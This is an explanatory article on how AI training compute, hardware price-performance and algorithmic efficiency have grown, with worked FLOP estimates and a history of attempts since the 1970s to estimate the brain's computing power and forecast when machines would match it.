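# Trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency for AI, and how they compare with brains

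## What is counted: computing power, algorithmic efficiency and learning

The amount of computation that goes into AI systems has grown exponentially for decades, at first mainly because computers became cheaper and later also because developers spent far more money on each system. Researchers have also found better methods and data, so the same result now takes much less computation. People who study these trends often compare them with the computation that brains and biological evolution performed on the way to human intelligence, hoping to estimate when machines might match people and whether people could still control them. Measuring and comparing these amounts of computation requires a common unit.

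### Operations, chips and dollars

The unit of computation is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. The two abbreviations are often confused, but FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s measures speed. Nvidia's V100 chip, introduced in 2017, has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. "Compute", as a noun, means an amount of computation, usually stated as a total in FLOP.

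Chips often do a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, which some software counts as one operation. *Estimation*, a guide to the research institute Epoch AI's database of AI models, counts it as two, as chip makers do. Epoch AI also counts an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one on more precise 32-bit numbers. Some papers measure computation in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the computation a machine does in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

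Price-performance is the amount of computation that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. It can improve while the fastest chip stays the same, if that chip gets cheaper.

The AI models discussed here are neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the network examples and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. Running the model, also called inference, applies the trained parameters to new input. Training takes an enormous amount of computation but happens once, while inference takes more computation every time somebody uses the model. Published figures for training compute normally cover only the final version of a model and leave out experiments and abandoned attempts.

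### Six operations per parameter per token

Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, the standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the 6 for the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Training alternates between two passes through the network. In the forward pass, the network predicts the next token. It multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that this takes about twice as much computation because each layer needs two calculations. One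 finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's input, which the previous layer needs for its own calculations. Each takes about as much work as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter, for a total of 6.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

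6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

OpenAI's own paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, from a slightly more exact parameter count. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) estimates that a large cluster of chips could train a model of this size in 34 days. Spread over 34 days, GPT-3's total averages about 10^17 FLOP/s. Epoch AI puts the total for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 1,600 times as much. Under the guidelines in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute above 10^23 FLOP is one sign that a model counts as "general-purpose".

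The 6ND rule is an approximation with known errors. It leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which a transformer compares tokens with one another. OpenAI's paper ignored this computation because it was typically under 10% of the total for the models in question. The rule also overcounts if N includes the embedding table, which turns each token into numbers by lookup, without arithmetic. For the original 2017 transformer, Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The rule gives 9.6 × 10^18 with all 213 million parameters and 6.8 × 10^18 without the embedding tables.

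A larger error is possible with "mixture-of-experts" models, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the network. For these models, N must be the number of active parameters. Trinity Large, a recent example, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token, and a training corpus of 17 trillion tokens. Training on the corpus once takes about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count would overstate that figure thirtyfold.

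Reinforcement learning requires a separate calculation because the model has to write the practice answers it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) keeps 6ND for ordinary training but counts 8 FLOP per parameter for each token of practice answers, 2 to write it and 6 to learn from it. The figure rises to 10 if a second, fixed copy of the model also reads the answers for comparison.

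When developers do not publish N and D, analysts estimate training compute from the hardware, as number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s × utilization. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, typically 30 to 50% in large runs, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. ImageGPT, an OpenAI model that generates images, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. At an assumed utilization of 0.3, its training compute was 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

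None of these figures is precise. Epoch AI labels its best estimates "confident", meaning that the true value has a 90% probability of being within a factor of 3 either way. For "speculative" estimates, which include the one for GPT-4, the factor is 31. A threefold error is small compared with the growth in the quantity being estimated, which has increased more than a thousandfold since GPT-3.

### From yearly factors to doubling times

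Some authors report growth as a factor per year and others as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 5) and grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

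The annual growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, so algorithmic efficiency grew by 2^(12/8), or 2.8×, a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to growth of 5.3× to 1.8× a year.

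Small differences in a yearly growth factor become very large over time. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of training compute is 4× to 6× a year. Over ten years, 4× a year compounds to about a one-million-fold increase, and 6× to about a 60-million-fold increase.

### Scaling laws

More compute would be of little interest if it did not buy better models in some regular way. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that regularity. The usual yardstick is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen; lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes and found that, with ample data, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters:

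L(N) = (N_c / N)^α, with α ≈ 0.076

N_c is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is split into tokens. The exponent α matters more, because it determines how quickly the loss falls as N grows. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, whether the model started with a million parameters or a billion. The relation is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

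The same paper gives an exponent of about 0.05 for training compute, if the developer always picks the best model size for the compute budget. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would take 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million times the compute. The returns diminish steeply but predictably, and this predictability persuaded developers to pay for larger runs. The trend cannot continue for ever, because no model can predict text perfectly, and the revised law of 2022 adds a constant for the loss that no amount of compute removes. The formula also does not show which skills a model gains when its loss falls by a few per cent, and it may not hold outside the range of the experiments it was fitted to.

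### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Now draw a graph with training compute along the bottom and performance up the side, and plot what one method achieves at each budget. The result is a rising curve. A better method reaches every level of performance with less compute, so its curve lies further to the left. Algorithmic progress is this leftward shift, and the factor by which the required compute falls is the compute-efficiency gain. Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, explains the idea in this way and then defines

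effective compute = compute-efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose a model needed 10^23 FLOP to reach a certain test score in 2020, but needs only 2.5 × 10^22 with the methods of 2022. Algorithmic efficiency has then improved by a factor of 4. A developer who uses 10^23 FLOP in 2022 gets a model as good as 4 × 10^23 FLOP would have produced in 2020. The developer's effective compute is therefore 4 × 10^23 "2020 FLOP", although only 10^23 operations were performed. Effective compute always depends on the chosen reference date and performance test.

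The two factors multiply, so their growth rates do too. If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency grows 2.8× a year, their product grows 14× a year, doubling about every three months. The product could grow anywhere from 9× to 26× a year given Ho and colleagues' confidence interval for efficiency growth, and uncertainty about compute growth would widen that range.

"Algorithmic" is a slightly misleading word here, since better training data also improves efficiency. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) reports that selected and rewritten data let models match strong public ones across many languages with 4 to 10 times less compute. In one comparison, a DatologyAI model trained with 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP beat a rival trained with 1.9 × 10^23. The claim needs some caution because DatologyAI's business is building such datasets. Some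 of the tenfold saving also reflects the rival's design, since it has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on 28 trillion tokens. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the best use of compute for a model of about that size is some 20 to 30 billion tokens. Developers overtrain small models in this way because they need less compute to run afterwards.

Using a single efficiency factor also assumes that better algorithms reduce the computation needed by the same proportion at every budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that some innovations save proportionally more at larger budgets.

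### Neurons, synapses and two kinds of learning

Brains compute with neurons, cells that signal to one another with spikes. A spike is an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down the neuron's output fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where an arriving spike makes the next neuron more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes how strong they are. Most neuroscientists think these changes are a main basis of memory and skill.

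A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and, according to the textbook chapter *Computational Foundations*, about 100 trillion synapses, compared with some 50 million synapses in a fruit fly. Synapses are similar to parameters in that both set how strongly one unit acts on the next, and a human brain has almost 600 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters. But nobody knows how comparable the two are. A synapse's effect varies with timing and recent use, and it acts only when a spike arrives, while a dense network like GPT-3 uses every parameter to process every token.

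Training can be compared with evolution, which over hundreds of millions of years shaped the genome that builds a brain, and with the learning that a single brain does between birth and adulthood. All three are optimisation in a loose sense, because something changes repeatedly and the changes that do better by some measure persist. In training, the parameters change and the measure is the loss. In evolution, genomes change by mutation and recombination, and those that leave more surviving offspring become more common, though nobody chose that measure. In lifetime learning, synapses change, but neuroscientists have not settled what the measure is or whether there is a single one, so this process fits the description least well.

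Analysts disagree over whether training more closely resembles evolution or lifetime learning. One argument for lifetime learning is that in both, a fixed architecture adjusts its connection strengths in response to experience. The genome also looks too small to hold what training produces. It has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, less than one bit for every 10,000 synapses, so it cannot specify the strength of each synapse. Evolution must have passed on something closer to a building plan and a set of learning rules, and individual experience has to fill in much of the rest.

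Those who favour the comparison with evolution reply that a network begins training with random parameters, whereas a newborn's brain already has specialised regions, reflexes, drives and a readiness for language, so training has to supply some of what infants inherit. They can also point out that GPT-3, once trained, picks up a new task from a few examples in its input without any change to its parameters. If this corresponds to learning within a lifetime, then training corresponds to what came before birth.

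Neither childhood learning nor evolution is an exact analogy for training a neural network. Engineers choose a network's architecture and learning rule, whereas evolution shaped both in animals, and counts of training FLOP leave out the years of human research behind the engineers' choices. Yet the choice of analogy matters a great deal for forecasts based on biology. One human childhood is a tiny part of the history of all the animals whose lives and deaths shaped the genome, so estimates of the compute needed to match people differ by many orders of magnitude depending on which analogy the analyst uses.

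## Cheaper computers and the first estimates of the brain's computing power, 1965 to 2008

### Moore's law

Computers became cheaper largely because manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto a chip. Moore (1965) described this trend in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* when he was research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, three years before he co-founded Intel. Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also makes a defect that ruins the circuit more likely, so the cost per component is lowest at some intermediate number. Moore estimated that this number was 50 in 1965 and found that it had roughly doubled every year. He expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, which would give 65,000 components by 1975. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that he drew his trend line through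 five data points.

The forecast held up well over the next ten years, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, explained what had driven the growth. Yearly doubling since 1959 had multiplied the number of components per chip by about 65,000. Chips had become 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had fit 32 times as many components into the same space, which together explains a factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from better circuit design that wasted less of the surface. Moore thought better design could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s. People usually mean this two-year doubling when they say "Moore's law", although many accounts mistakenly give 18 months, which would produce a 100-fold increase over ten years instead of a 32-fold one.

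Moore counted components, which is different from measuring price-performance. A chip with twice as many transistors may run a program twice as fast or hardly any faster, depending on its design, its clock speed and how quickly memory supplies it with data. It may also cost more.

### What a computation cost

Nordhaus (2007), an economist at Yale, measured the cost of computation directly in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. He collected data on 253 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. He measured speed relative to a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. No single test suits both an adding machine and a PC, so he linked several. He used addition times for the earliest machines, then formulas that combine arithmetic speed with features such as memory size, and finally suites of real programs.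 His cost figures include running expenses and the price of the machine spread over its life.

An index linked together like this could accumulate large errors over a trillionfold range. To check his, Nordhaus had a Dell PC perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. In this test the PC was 4.7 × 10^11 times as fast as a person, close to the 4.1 × 10^11 his index gave.

He found that the inflation-adjusted cost of a computation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006. Nearly all of this fall came after a break in the trend around 1944. The cost then fell by 37% a year until 1980 and by 64% a year afterwards. These are logarithmic rates, so at 64% a dollar buys e^0.64, or 1.9, times as much computation each year, doubling every 13 months. At 37%, doubling takes 22 months. Moore's two-year doubling corresponds to only 35% a year. Computation was therefore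 getting cheaper rapidly before integrated circuits existed, and after 1980 its cost fell much faster than transistor counts alone would suggest.

The pace was uneven. Between 1975 and 1985, price-performance took more than three years to double, and Nordhaus could not determine why. His estimates also show prices falling much faster than the official ones do. The US government's price index for computers fell by roughly 20% a year between 1969 and 2004, while his series fell by about 50%. Part of the gap exists because buyers pay for more than computation. In late 2005 an $809 Dell PC contained a $218 processor, and the prices of the disk, the case and the other parts fell more slowly.

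For decades, part of the gain came from faster clocks. A processor's clock sets the pace of its steps, and the median machine in Nordhaus's data went from 180 million cycles a second in the 1990s to 1.8 billion in 2000–2006. Moore noted in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster without producing more heat per unit of area. This held as long as engineers could lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistors. By the mid-2000s, lower voltages made transistors leak too much current when switched off. So voltages stopped falling, faster clocks made chips hotter, and clock speeds levelled off at a few billion cycles a second. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which helps only if a program can divide its work among them. Neural networks can, because most of their multiplications do not depend on one another.

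Computation kept getting cheaper after clock speeds stopped rising. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) took new types of chip and cloud computing into account and found that the cost of computation fell quickly through the 2000s, with the decline slowing in the mid-2010s.

### Moravec against McCarthy

In the 1970s, many leading researchers thought AI already had enough computing power, in which case cheaper computers would not matter for the field. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and founded Stanford's AI laboratory, believed that existing machines were fast enough and that the field needed better ideas. His doctoral student Hans Moravec disagreed. Moravec was trying to make a computer see, and the laboratory's PDP-10, which executed about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS), was far too slow for this.

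Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated how much slower computers were than the brain. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as ten million-point images a second. He supposed that the brain applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as edge detection, to each image, because the visual cortex is about 1,000 times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one operation. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. A PDP-10 computer took 160 seconds to perform one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec also made a cruder estimate, based on 40 billion neurons that can each switch 1,000 times a second, and again found that the computer was about a million times too slow. A million PDP-10s would perform about 10^12 operations per second, the figure he later gave for his estimates of the 1970s.

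Moravec compared AI without computing power to flight without a strong engine. He argued that with enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the wings later. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he added that researchers avoided the subject partly because they feared funders would decide AI was impractical.

McCarthy replied in 1976 with *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times as powerful, and he thought existing computers could achieve it if people programmed them well enough. He conceded that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase. His best argument was that if researchers really had brute-force solutions that were merely slow, Moravec could run one and show the result. By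 Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 should take 160,000 seconds, or about two days, to analyze one picture completely, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

This is a good objection to the claim that the programs already existed, but a weaker one to the claim that slow computers hold research back, because someone who must wait two days for each result will try very few ideas. In *Basic Questions*, a later set of answers for the public, McCarthy still held that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough, if only people knew how to program them. Moravec answered in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) that this might be plausible for reasoning but was preposterous for sight and hearing, where the raw data alone would overwhelm such a machine.

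Moravec also attributed AI's slow progress to a lack of computing power. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) pointed out that general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, because laboratories bought less expensive machines as prices fell. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) traces this change from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990 the power available to a program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive long distances. The timing fits Moravec's view, but better software could also explain the progress, since programs that learned from examples spread in the 1990s too. Moravec would say that faster machines made those programs practical,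 which is probably true, but the programs also depended on new ideas.

### From the retina to the whole brain

For his later estimates, Moravec looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job a program could already do. He chose the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion before sending signals to the brain. Robot vision programs detected edges and motion too, so he could count their instructions. The 1998 calculation goes as follows:

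1,000,000 detections per image × 100 instructions per detection × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

10^9 × 100,000 (brain volume ÷ retina volume) = 10^14 instructions per second

The number of detections comes from the million fibres of the optic nerve, each of which reports on one patch of the image. The factor of 100,000 is the weak part of the estimate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that for his book *Mind Children* (1988) he had scaled up the same retina figure by number of neurons and got 10^13. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the answer tenfold. Neither version is exact. The neuron counts he gave in 1998, 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, give a ratio of only 1,000 and a total of 10^12. His dimensions for the retina, at most a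 square centimetre in area and half a millimetre thick, give a volume ratio of at least 30,000, so a ratio of 100,000 requires a retina well below those limits.

More fundamentally, Moravec's estimate assumes that efficient code can replace the rest of the brain as easily as the retina. At 10^14 instructions per second, each of 100 billion neurons gets 1,000 instructions a second. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), he acknowledged that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for programs that imitate what groups of about 1,000 neurons achieve together, and nobody had such programs for most of the brain. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he called the step from the retina to the whole brain a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". Later researchers have revised the figures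 for both the retina and the brain.

Moravec's one check on his estimate came from chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second at chess, or 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for a brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and concluded that the match supported the estimate.

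The check supports the figure only weakly, because he had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If he had estimated 10^16 for the brain, he could have put Kasparov's efficiency at 1/3,000 and found that plausible too. The computing power needed for championship chess was not fixed, either. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on a PC that examined about 8 million positions a second, 1/25 of Deep Blue's rate. The same reasoning would imply that Kramnik's brain was far less efficient at chess than Kasparov's.

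### Larger estimates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, or 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected supercomputers to reach this level around 2010 and $1,000 personal computers around 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he used 10^16 for matching what a brain does and 10^19 for simulating a particular person's brain in detail. He predicted there that machines would pass for human in conversation by 2029, and he dated the "singularity", when machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition, to 2045. His target was larger than Moravec's, but he expected cheap hardware to reach it no later because he assumed that the growth of computing power would itself keep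 accelerating.

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain. An emulation would copy a particular brain from a detailed scan and simulate it, so nobody would need to understand how the brain produces thought. The requirement depends on how much detail the simulation must include, so they estimated it for each level of detail, along with the earliest year in which $1 million would buy that much computing power.

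| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 |
| Also the small molecules in cells | 10^25 | 2044 |
| Also the proteins | 10^26 | 2048 |
| Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 |
| Also the locations of those complexes | 10^30 | 2063 |
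| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 |

The range covers 28 orders of magnitude. Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap expected the answer to lie between 10^18 and 10^25, which is still 10,000 to 100 billion times Moravec's figure. The estimates are compatible, because copying every neuron's activity can take far more computation than achieving the same result another way. Any figure for the brain's computing power therefore depends on what the computer is supposed to reproduce.

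### What happened to the dates

Later accounts often cite only one date from Moravec's forecast. *Hans Moravec*, a wiki page that retells a 2021 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, says he predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. *Mind Children* predicts that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power for human-level AI by 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Moravec thought the cheaper machines mattered more because, as he wrote in 1998, nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to do the work of one person.

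HumanProgress' *Vastly cheaper computation*, an article from a website that tracks living standards, puts the price of 10^9 FLOP/s at $0.03 in late 2017. One can check the dates for cheap machines against such prices, but only roughly, because Moravec counted instructions and the prices usually refer to peak speed.

| Forecast | Computing power | Machine and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | about 10^12 | $1 million of hardware, about 1986 | Needed a 1,000-fold fall in cost; Nordhaus's trend for 1975–85 gives about 9-fold |
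| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer, before 2010 | Virginia Tech built one for about $6 million by 2004 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 computer, by 2030 | About $300 in late 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Largest supercomputers, about 2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L ran at 2.8 × 10^14 by November 2006 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Home computer, before 2030 | About $3,000 in late 2017 |

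These forecasts were good, except for the first, which assumed that the microprocessor would make prices collapse. Kurzweil's forecasts were less accurate. Supercomputers passed 10^16 FLOP/s in 2011 and 2 × 10^16 in 2013, slightly later than he predicted, but 10^16 FLOP/s cost $300,000 at the late-2017 price, far more than the $1,000 he predicted for about 2020. Sandberg and Bostrom predicted that $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s in 2019, but at the same late-2017 price it would have cost $30 million. Both price forecasts assumed that prices would keep falling as fast as they had in earlier decades, but the decline was slowing.

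Moravec's forecasts of what machines would do with the hardware were much less accurate. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade should make reptile-like robots possible. By his own figures, computer power did increase that much, from 1 MIPS in 1990 to 1,000 in 2000. But in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he compared his 1,000-MIPS robots to guppies, and expected lizard-like robots, with 5,000 MIPS and able to do almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2010. Desktop computers soon had that much power. The 1,100 Macintoshes in the Virginia Tech supercomputer averaged about 9,000 million operations a second each. But no household robot that could do almost any simple chore was on sale in 2010.

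The forecasts did not estimate how much computation or human effort it would take to find the right software. Their figures in operations per second described machines that already had it. Moravec expected robot minds to evolve step by step as computers improved, and in 1998 he suggested that factories might train them on supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as the computers inside the robots. But he never estimated how long the training would take, so he had no total amount of computation to compare with his hardware trend.

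GPT-3 shows how large the omission can be. It needs about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token, so a computer running at Moravec's 10^14 FLOP/s could produce about 285 tokens a second. Training GPT-3, which took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, would take the same computer about 100 years. It would take McCarthy's 1-MIPS machine about ten billion years, even if every instruction did a floating-point operation. McCarthy could still have answered that a far more efficient program exists and nobody has found it.

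## Training runs grow faster than chips improve, 2012 to 2022

Until about 2010, the compute used to train AI systems grew roughly in line with Moore's law. It then began to double about every six months, far faster than chips improved. Developers had moved neural networks onto graphics processors, and companies then bought more of these chips for each run.

### Graphics processors

A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip made for drawing images in video games. It works out the colours of thousands of pixels at once, so it has many small units that do the same arithmetic on different numbers. Neural networks need much the same kind of arithmetic. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) dates the idea of using GPUs for machine learning to at least 2005, and researchers were training image-recognition networks on them by 2006.

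The method became famous in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won by a wide margin in the ImageNet competition for recognising objects in photographs. Its developers at the University of Toronto had trained it on 1.2 million images in five to six days, using two graphics cards made for gaming.

### A 300,000-fold increase

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the compute used to train 15 systems in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). These included AlexNet, Google's neural translation system and AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. They chose well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail for an estimate.

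Where they could, they estimated the compute in two ways. For AlexNet, they counted the operations in the network:

1.2 million images × 90 passes through the data × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

The 2 and the 3 make up the same factor of 6 as in the 6ND rule. They also worked from the hardware, assuming that the chips ran at a third of their peak speed:

2 GPUs × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

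The agreement is closer than one should expect in general. OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of 2 or 3, which is good enough for a quantity that grew as much as this one did. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, took about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. The fitted doubling time was 3.4 months, which means growth of 11.5× a year. Doubling every two years would have produced a 7-fold increase over the same period. (The research group AI Impacts quotes an earlier version of the post, which used the mistaken 18-month form of Moore's law and gave 12-fold.)

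In 2019 OpenAI added older systems, going back to the perceptron, an early neural network from 1959. The compute used to train these systems had doubled about every two years until 2012. The "AI winters", periods when funding and enthusiasm for AI collapsed, did not visibly change this trend.

The data cover only systems that used a lot of compute, and important work did not always need that much. The original transformer has mattered far more to the field than AlphaGo Zero, also from 2017, but OpenAI estimates that the transformer took roughly 1/20,000 as much compute.

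### Three eras and a disputed rate

Sevilla and colleagues repeated the exercise with 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. They included systems that learned from data, had published experimental results and improved on earlier systems. Each system also had to be notable, for instance because its paper had more than 1,000 citations. Recent papers had had little time to collect citations, so they chose systems from 2020 onwards subjectively. After removing a few systems with unusually little compute, they fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute.

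| Period and systems | Number of systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Late 2015 to 2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The first row is the least certain because it covers 58 years with only 19 systems. The paper gives its figure as 18 months in one place and rounds it to 20 in another. The change of pace around 2010 is much clearer than its exact date. Training compute did not jump in any one year, and the rates hardly change if the second era starts in 2012 with AlexNet. Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010 because several groups were already running competitive deep networks on GPUs by then.

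The large-scale systems begin with AlphaGo in late 2015. They used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the earlier trend would have predicted, and large companies paid for them. The category is partly subjective, because Sevilla and colleagues picked the systems by eye and then chose a numerical threshold that reproduced their choice. They say they are not confident in the distinction, but moving the threshold changes the doubling times only slightly.

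Most of the difference between the doubling times of 3.4 and 5.7 months comes from the choice of period. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, compute doubles every 3.7 months between AlexNet and the end of 2017, which is about the period OpenAI studied, and every 4.5 months from then until February 2022. A single line through both periods gives 5.7 months, slower than either part, because the two shorter lines do not meet. The earlier line ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the later one starts at about 5 × 10^19, partly because several enormous Go programs came at the end of the earlier period and pulled its line up.

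AlphaGo Zero has a large effect on estimates of growth. It came at the end of OpenAI's data, which made growth look fast. In 2021, another analyst, Lyzhov, used it as the starting point and found that growth had almost stopped, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute. Epoch AI leaves AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master out of its trend for this reason. It also argues that they are unusual, since most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data.

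Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations. Either one trend slowed after 2017, or a second trend of very expensive systems split off in 2015 and OpenAI had mixed the two. They preferred the second because the compute used by ordinary systems kept growing at about the same rate throughout. In either case, the 3.4-month doubling time poorly predicted the largest runs. If it had continued after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of mid-2020 would have used more than 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but it used only 1.5 times as much.

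### Dollars, days and chips

The fastest growth was clearly too expensive to last. OpenAI thought that the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 had cost a few million dollars to buy, and since the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, it concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". But at constant chip prices, the hardware for a run would go from $5 million to $1 trillion in about 18 doublings, which take five years at 3.4 months each. Falling chip prices would add some months. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, raised this problem within two months of OpenAI's post and expected the trend to meet financial and physical limits within the decade.

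To see how much of the growth came from money, one can split training compute into three factors:

training compute = dollars per day × days × FLOP per dollar

AlexNet can be compared with Neural Architecture Search, a Google project of 2016 that trained 12,800 networks to find a good design automatically. OpenAI's figures for the two are:

| | AlexNet | Neural Architecture Search | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
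| GPUs | 2 | 800 | 400× |
| Days | 5.5 | 28 | 5.1× |
| Peak FLOP/s per GPU | 1.58 × 10^12 | 4.2 × 10^12 | 2.7× |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10^17 | 2.7 × 10^21 | 5,400× |

If we assume that both kinds of GPU cost the same per day, spending per day rose 400-fold, the run lasted 5.1 times as long, and a dollar bought 2.7 times as much computation. On a logarithmic scale, spending per day accounts for 70% of the increase, the run's length for 19% and price-performance for 11%. The true share of price-performance is smaller, because Google used data-centre chips that cost far more than AlexNet's gaming cards.

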